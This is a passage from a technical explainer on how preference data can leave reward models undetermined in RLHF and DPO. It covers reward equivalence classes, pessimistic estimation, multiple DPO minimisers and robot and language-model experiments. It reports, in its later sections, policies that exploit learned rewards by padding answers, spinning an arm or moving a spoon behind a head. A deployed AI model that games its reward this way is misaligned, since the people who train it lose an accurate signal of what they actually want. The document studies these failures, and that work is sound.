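Solving this for $r$ and substituting it into the objective gives $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_r)$. The divergence is zero if $\pi=\pi_r$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi_r$ is the unique optimum.

Now add a constant $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to the prompt. The numerator of $\pi_r$ and the sum $Z(x)$ both grow by the factor $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, which cancels. The same fact is visible in the policy's log-odds between two responses,

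$$\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_r(y'\mid x)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}+\frac{r(x,y)-r(x,y')}{\beta},$$

which contain only a reward difference within the prompt. If the reference policy writes two answers equally often, $\beta=1$ and their rewards differ by $\ln3$, the trained policy writes the better one 75% of the time, whether the rewards are near 0 or near 1,000.

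The constants also leave the average policy gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all the responses always sum to one, but they can make individual sampled gradients noisier. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) mentions that earlier work normalised rewards to average zero for every prompt to reduce variance.

### Equivalence classes in DPO

Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, which is the change that Zhao's proposition allows. Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy under the objective above, so recovering any reward in the right equivalence class is enough.

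DPO picks one member automatically. It writes the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and since the probabilities under $\pi$ sum to one, this reward satisfies

$$\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}=1 .$$

Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ puts any reward into this form without changing its class, so DPO loses no policies by using it. Only one member of each class satisfies the equation, because adding a nonzero constant would multiply the left-hand side by a factor other than 1.

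The normalisation is a convention, like setting a leaderboard's scores to sum to zero. In the example with two equally likely answers and a gap of $\ln3$, DPO's implicit rewards are 0.41 and −0.69. A prompt with two excellent answers and one with two terrible answers would both give these values if the gap were the same.

These results show that a policy doesn't depend on the prompt constants, but the comparisons may still leave other parts of the reward undetermined. If annotators' comparisons split the responses to one prompt into several disconnected components, rewards from different equivalence classes can fit the data equally well, and they generally lead to different policies.

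### Uses that keep the constants

The constants cancel only if the reward is used solely to compare responses to the same prompt. A fixed threshold violates this condition. Suppose a chatbot shows its best answer only if the reward is above zero and otherwise declines to reply. The constants then affect which questions it answers, even though they don't affect which answer it would give.

Averages across prompts can mislead in the same way. If a model's average reward is 3 on poetry and 1 on tax questions, the gap may come entirely from the constants, so it doesn't show that the model needs more practice with tax.

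Filtering prompts by reward affects the policy indirectly. If a developer drops the 20% of prompts with the lowest average reward, the choice of training prompts depends partly on constants that the preference data doesn't determine. The optimal policy for each remaining prompt is still correct, but a network shares its parameters across prompts, so it may learn less about the topics that the filter removed.

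Clipping can also make the prompt constant affect the trained policy. If the training code caps every reward at 5, rewards of 4 and 3 keep their gap of 1. If the prompt constant is 3 higher, the rewards are 7 and 6 before the cap and both 5 after it, so the reward no longer favors the better answer.

In a conversation with several turns, the policy influences which prompts come next. Suppose one opening reply usually leads the user to ask about poetry and another leads to a tax question. If the training objective adds up rewards across turns, and annotators compared replies only within each turn, the constants for the two follow-up prompts can determine which opening reply scores better. The cancellation proof doesn't apply here because it covers only a single choice of response, with prompts that the policy can't influence. Potential shaping is the exception, because its state-dependent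 terms cancel along the whole trajectory.

### Responses that differ along an unidentified direction

With a linear reward, the log-odds formula depends on the weights only through $c\cdot w$, where $c$ is the feature difference between two responses to the same prompt. Every maximum-likelihood estimate therefore gives the same optimal policy exactly when $c$ lies in the row space of $X$ for every pair of responses to the same prompt that the reference policy can produce.

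In the two-feature example, every comparison had a difference of (1, 1) in correct claims and length, and every estimate satisfied $w_1+w_2=\ln3$. Suppose the policy now chooses between a concise answer and a longer one that has one fewer correct claim and 100 more words. Subtracting the longer answer's features from the concise answer's gives (1, −1), so the log-odds of writing the concise answer are $(w_1-w_2)/\beta$ if the reference policy writes both equally often.

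| Weights on (correct claims, length) | Concise answer, $\beta=1$ | Concise answer, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1.10, 0) | 75% | 99.998% |
| (0.55, 0.55) | 50% | 50% |
| (0, 1.10) | 25% | 0.002% |

All three weight vectors have the same likelihood. With a weak penalty, one trains a policy that almost always writes the concise answer and another trains a policy that almost never does.

The KL penalty offers little protection here because the reference policy already writes both answers. Moving from an even split to always writing one of them gives a divergence of only $\ln2\approx0.69$. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty is 0.07 units of reward, while the reward gap in the top and bottom rows is 1.10.

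Choosing the middle row, as a vanishing ridge penalty does, is also risky because it adds 0.55 to the reward for every extra 100 words. An answer with one fewer correct claim and 300 more words then scores 1.10 higher. If annotators care only about correctness, with true weights (1.10, 0), that answer is 1.10 worse. The policy can earn more reward from the length weight, which the data don't determine, when it has more freedom to lengthen its answers.

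Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to preserve the correct ranking, so any increasing function of the true reward would do. This is right for picking the best of several sampled answers, but not for the KL-regularised policy, whose probabilities depend on the sizes of the reward gaps. Asking only for the ranking also doesn't help with an unidentified direction, because a contrast that can take any value can have either sign, which leaves the ranking undetermined.

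The data don't determine even the single best response unless they determine all the contrasts. Suppose one estimate ranks response $y$ first, and the difference between two candidates lies outside the row space. Then the difference between $y$ and at least one of them is also outside it, so another estimate with the same likelihood ranks that candidate above $y$.

### How a greedy policy can fail

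Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study how errors in a linear reward affect a policy. Their bound on the weights uses a norm that depends on the comparisons. For a positive semidefinite matrix $A$, write $\lVert v\rVert_A=\sqrt{v^{\top}Av}$. Let $w^*$ be the true weights and $M$ the second-moment matrix of the difference vectors. For any $\lambda>0$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

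$$\lVert\hat w-w^*\rVert_{M+\lambda I}\le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}+\lambda B^2}.$$

Here $C$ is a constant, $B$ is an assumed limit on the length of the weights, and $\gamma$ is a lower bound on $p(1-p)$ for the compared pairs. The bound is tight in directions that many comparisons inform. Along an unidentified direction, $M$ contributes nothing, so the bound only limits the error to some multiple of $B$, which was essentially assumed already.

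Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to sum to zero, which they say ensures identifiability. That is true when the scores are free and the comparison graph is connected, but in the two-feature example the constraint would override the sum that the data determine and leave $w_1-w_2$ undetermined. Their bound doesn't require identifiability, however, and they allow the algorithm to return any maximiser.

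A good fit in this norm doesn't guarantee a good policy. Their counterexample has one prompt and four responses, with true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Response 4 is the best. Annotators compare response 1 with response 2 in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, which gives a precise estimate of the weight on the second feature. Only the remaining comparison, between responses 2 and 3, gives information about the first feature. With probability 27%, the annotator picks response 2, although it is worse. If that happens and the sample is large, the estimated weight on the first feature is positive, and the policy that takes the highest estimated reward chooses response 1 or 2, losing at least 1 unit of reward compared with response 4.

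Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss stays above 0.1 however many times annotators compare responses 1 and 2. For large $n$ the loss is about 0.27, since the single misleading answer is enough to cause failure. The average fit to the compared pairs still becomes almost perfect, because the badly estimated weight affects only one pair in $n$.

The true choice probabilities for the two compared pairs would determine the weights on both features that vary, so this example isn't strictly non-identifiable. The problem is that annotators compared one of the pairs only once. This also leaves the data separated, so the estimate is finite only because of the limit $B$. Without that comparison, the example would be strictly non-identifiable. The first weight would be completely free, and the choice between response 1 and response 4 could depend on a tie-breaking rule.

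### Pessimism about uncertain rewards

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is to judge each policy by the lowest reward that is plausible given the data. Let $\bar\phi_\pi$ be the average features of the responses that policy $\pi$ chooses, and let $v$ be the features of some reference response. The pessimistic algorithm maximises

$$(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\cdot\hat w-f\,\big\lVert(M+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\rVert ,$$

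where $f$ is the right-hand side of the error bound. The subtracted term is large if the policy differs from the reference in a direction that few comparisons inform.

In the counterexample, let response 3 be the reference. Response 4 differs from it only in the second feature, so its penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Responses 1 and 2 also differ from it in the first feature, which still has just one comparison, so their penalty doesn't shrink. With enough data, the algorithm chooses response 4. Before that, it may stay with response 3, which loses only 0.1.

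With high probability, the pessimistic policy's loss compared with the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most a constant times

$$f\,\big\lVert(M+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^*}-v)\big\rVert .$$

The coverage condition requires this norm to stay bounded as the data grow. The comparisons must provide information about the difference between the best policy and the reference, but not about every weight. Zhu and colleagues also show that no method can improve on the rate by more than a constant factor for problems with this kind of coverage.

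If the best policy isn't covered, the guarantee still holds against any other policy that is. This is why pessimism avoids poorly covered responses, whether or not they are good. In the two-feature example, the data might fix $w_1+w_2=\ln3$ exactly, with the length of the weight vector known to be at most 4. Suppose a padded candidate differs from a reference answer by (1, 1) and a concise candidate differs from it by (1, −1). The padded answer is certainly better than the reference by 1.10, while the concise answer could be anywhere from 5.55 worse to 5.55 better, so a pessimistic policy chooses the padded one.

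That decision is wise if the true weights are (−2.00, 3.10), because the concise answer is then 5.10 worse than the reference. If they are (3.10, −2.00), the concise answer is 5.10 better, and the pessimistic policy gives up 4.00 units of reward. The comparisons are equally likely under both sets of weights, so collecting more of the same kind would not change the policy's choice.

The choice of reference $v$ can also change what a pessimistic policy does. Subtracting $v$ changes the penalty but not which policy has the highest estimated reward. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data. In the earlier four-item example, annotators compared A only with B and C only with D. With enough answers, a pessimistic policy with B as its reference chooses A, and one with D as its reference chooses C, although the comparisons can't determine whether A is better than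 C.

Zhu and colleagues point out that the algorithm may not be directly usable with neural networks, and they see the KL penalty as a practical substitute. It is an imperfect substitute because it discourages responses that the reference policy rarely produces, and these aren't always the responses whose rewards are uncertain. The concise and padded answers in the earlier table were equally common, so the penalty treated them alike.

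### Several minimisers of the DPO loss

DPO has the same ambiguity. *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; ICML 2025) shows that the DPO loss can have several minimisers, only one of which is the optimal policy for the true reward. The paper's main condition is that some response to a prompt never appears in a comparison. In that case, the loss has more than one minimiser if it has any.

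Take three responses that the reference policy writes equally often, with $\beta=1$. Annotators compare only the first two and prefer the first 3 times in 4. The DPO loss depends on the ratio of those two probabilities, which should be 3 to 1, and any probability left over can go to the third response:

| Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 (never compared) |
|---|---|---|
| 74% | 25% | 1% |
| 60% | 20% | 20% |
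| 3% | 1% | 96% |

All three policies have the same loss, up to rounding. The middle one is optimal if the third response is exactly as good as the second. The bottom one would be disastrous if the third response were harmful.

In the comparison graph, the third response is its own component. Requiring probabilities to sum to one fixes one constant per prompt, which leaves $K-1$ free constants for a prompt with $K$ components. Hong and colleagues also list as a cause of multiple minimisers the case where every other response has been compared only with the same winner. If that winner never lost, the data are separated and no finite estimate exists.

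Fitting a separate reward instead of using DPO would also leave the third response's score free, and the policy trained on that reward would be just as arbitrary. Almost every possible response to a prompt is missing from any real dataset, so the condition always holds if each response has its own free probability. However, a language model shares parameters between responses and its training starts from the reference policy, and both affect which minimiser it reaches. If the example had one free logit per response, gradient descent from the reference policy would end at probabilities of about 52%, 17% and 30%.

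Hong and colleagues propose a different model of preferences, in which the probability that people like response $y$ better than *every* other response is

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{r(x,y')}} .$$

They prove that its maximum-likelihood solution is unique and gives the optimal policy. They assume that only finitely many responses have any chance of being picked as the best, and that the rewards of all others tend to minus infinity. In the proof, the expected log-likelihood is greatest when the model's distribution equals the true one, and that distribution determines every reward difference between responses with positive probability.

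The theorem therefore assumes much richer data than pairwise comparisons provide. If we knew how often people would choose each response as the best, we would already know how the third response compares with the other two. With a finite sample of favourites, the estimate is unique only because the fit gives zero probability to any response that nobody chose.

Their practical method, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), makes a milder assumption. For each comparison, it contrasts the preferred answer with the rejected one and with answers to other prompts in the same batch. These "weak negatives" are assumed to be worse because they are off-topic. Without them, the loss is the same as DPO's. EPA therefore adds artificial comparisons that annotators never made for that prompt. These supply missing links in the comparison graph, but the off-topic answers always lose, so the added comparisons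 put no lower limit on their rewards.

Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the UltraFeedback dataset and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo:

| Method | Win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4% | 7.55 |
| EPA | 19.2% | 7.71 |
| DPO with a constant margin | 22.3% | 7.67 |
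| EPA with a constant margin | 23.0% | 7.68 |
| Weak negatives only | 9.4% | 6.57 |

With four answers per prompt instead of two, EPA reached 22.0%, compared with 17.3% for the best alternative trained on the same data.

These results suggest that the weak negatives help, but give only weak evidence that multiple minimisers were limiting DPO's performance. Adding a constant margin to DPO improved its win rate more than switching to EPA, even though a margin doesn't connect responses that annotators hadn't compared. The test has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a sampling error of roughly one percentage point. The paper also used MT-Bench scores to choose each method's checkpoint, which makes those scores a less independent measure. In a preliminary experiment that is more relevant to the theory, DPO training didn't leave mismatched answers with substantially lower implicit rewards than ordinary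 rejected answers. We might expect this result if the comparisons had left the rewards of mismatched answers largely undetermined.

### Experiments with misleading rewards

In the best-known experiments on this problem, Tien, He and colleagues (*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, 2022) trained neural rewards for three simulated robot tasks. They knew the true reward in each task and used it to generate 52,326 preferences. They then trained policies on the learned and true rewards for a million iterations each and averaged the results over three random seeds.

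| Task | Reward's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the policy trained on the true reward did, so the failures weren't due to poor optimisation. In the reaching task the scores were 45.0 and 3.4, although the higher-scoring policy mostly made the arm spin.

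The feeding task shows how dependent features can cause this. The true goal is to bring the spoon close to the mouth, but the learned reward favoured a low *signed* distance, which becomes negative behind the person's head. Most training trajectories approached from the front, where the signed distance equals the ordinary distance. If all of them had, a linear reward on these two features would have had an unidentified direction, as with correctness and length. The trained policy moved the spoon towards the back of the head, where the two features have opposite signs.

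The dependence wasn't exact, since some trajectories did reach the other side. Tien and colleagues found similar evidence when they removed features that had no effect on the true reward. In the reaching task, this greatly improved the policy but also slightly improved accuracy on held-out pairs, so the data contained some information against those features. The experiments are therefore closer to the case of small eigenvalues than to exact non-identifiability.

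Eisenstein and colleagues studied the same kind of failure in language models, using the 25 reward models described earlier. They found that training a policy against one reward model could fail to improve its score under another trained on the same data. Ensembles of reward models reduced the problem and generalised better than single models, especially when their members had different pretraining seeds rather than only different fine-tuning seeds.

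Taking the lowest score among an ensemble's members is a form of pessimism, but the ensemble can detect an undetermined contrast only if its members disagree about it. In the two-feature example, ten linear models that start from zero all end at (0.55, 0.55) under gradient descent. All ten give the same score difference between the concise and padded answers, although the data do not determine it. Different pretraining seeds give the members different features as well as different starting points, which may explain why ensembles that use them work better.

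Later work is consistent with this. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles that also adapted the network's internal layers resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads on shared features. It also reviews an approach that averages the parameters of several reward models. For a linear reward with fixed features, an average of maximum-likelihood estimates is also a maximum-likelihood estimate. Averaging many models with random starting points therefore brings the result close to the minimum-norm solution, which reduces the randomness but adds no information about the unidentified direction.

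Even the ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds didn't eliminate reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that all the members shared, which a policy could exploit without making them disagree.

### Non-identifiability, sampling error and misspecification

A policy can learn to pad its answers for several reasons. If all the comparisons had a feature difference of (1, 1), the cause may be non-identifiability. If half of them had a difference of (1, 1.1) instead, the cause may be sampling error, which enough preference labels on the same comparisons would remove.

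The reward can also be misspecified. Suppose annotators like longer answers up to 400 words and dislike them beyond that, but the training data contain only answers of 100 to 300 words, with plenty of variation in correctness that is independent of length. A linear reward then has identifiable weights, and more data make the estimates very precise, but the reward still gives a 2,000-word answer an excellent score. Neither an ensemble of such models nor a confidence interval would reveal this error, because every maximum-likelihood estimate has it.

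To tell which problem is present, a developer can apply the earlier row-space and standard-error checks to the responses the policy chooses between, rather than to the training pairs. If the data determine the reward difference precisely but new judgments of those responses disagree with the predicted probabilities, the reward model is probably misspecified.

Which of these categories a problem falls into can depend on the choice of features. A model with only the signed distance to the mouth is misspecified because it can't represent the true goal. Adding the ordinary distance fixes the misspecification, but introduces an unidentified direction in the weights if every trajectory approaches from the front.

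An agent can also learn a bad policy from a correct reward. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) distinguishes confusion during reward learning from goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though its training reward was right. In its example, the video game CoinRun, agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level could learn to run to the right instead of collecting the coin.

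None of these experiments isolates the effect of an exactly unidentified direction in the reward weights, and a direct test seems to be missing. Such a test would fix a set of features and comparisons that leaves a known direction undetermined, then train policies on two rewards that differ only along that direction and therefore have identical likelihoods. Any difference between the policies beyond the usual variation between training runs would come from the ambiguity.
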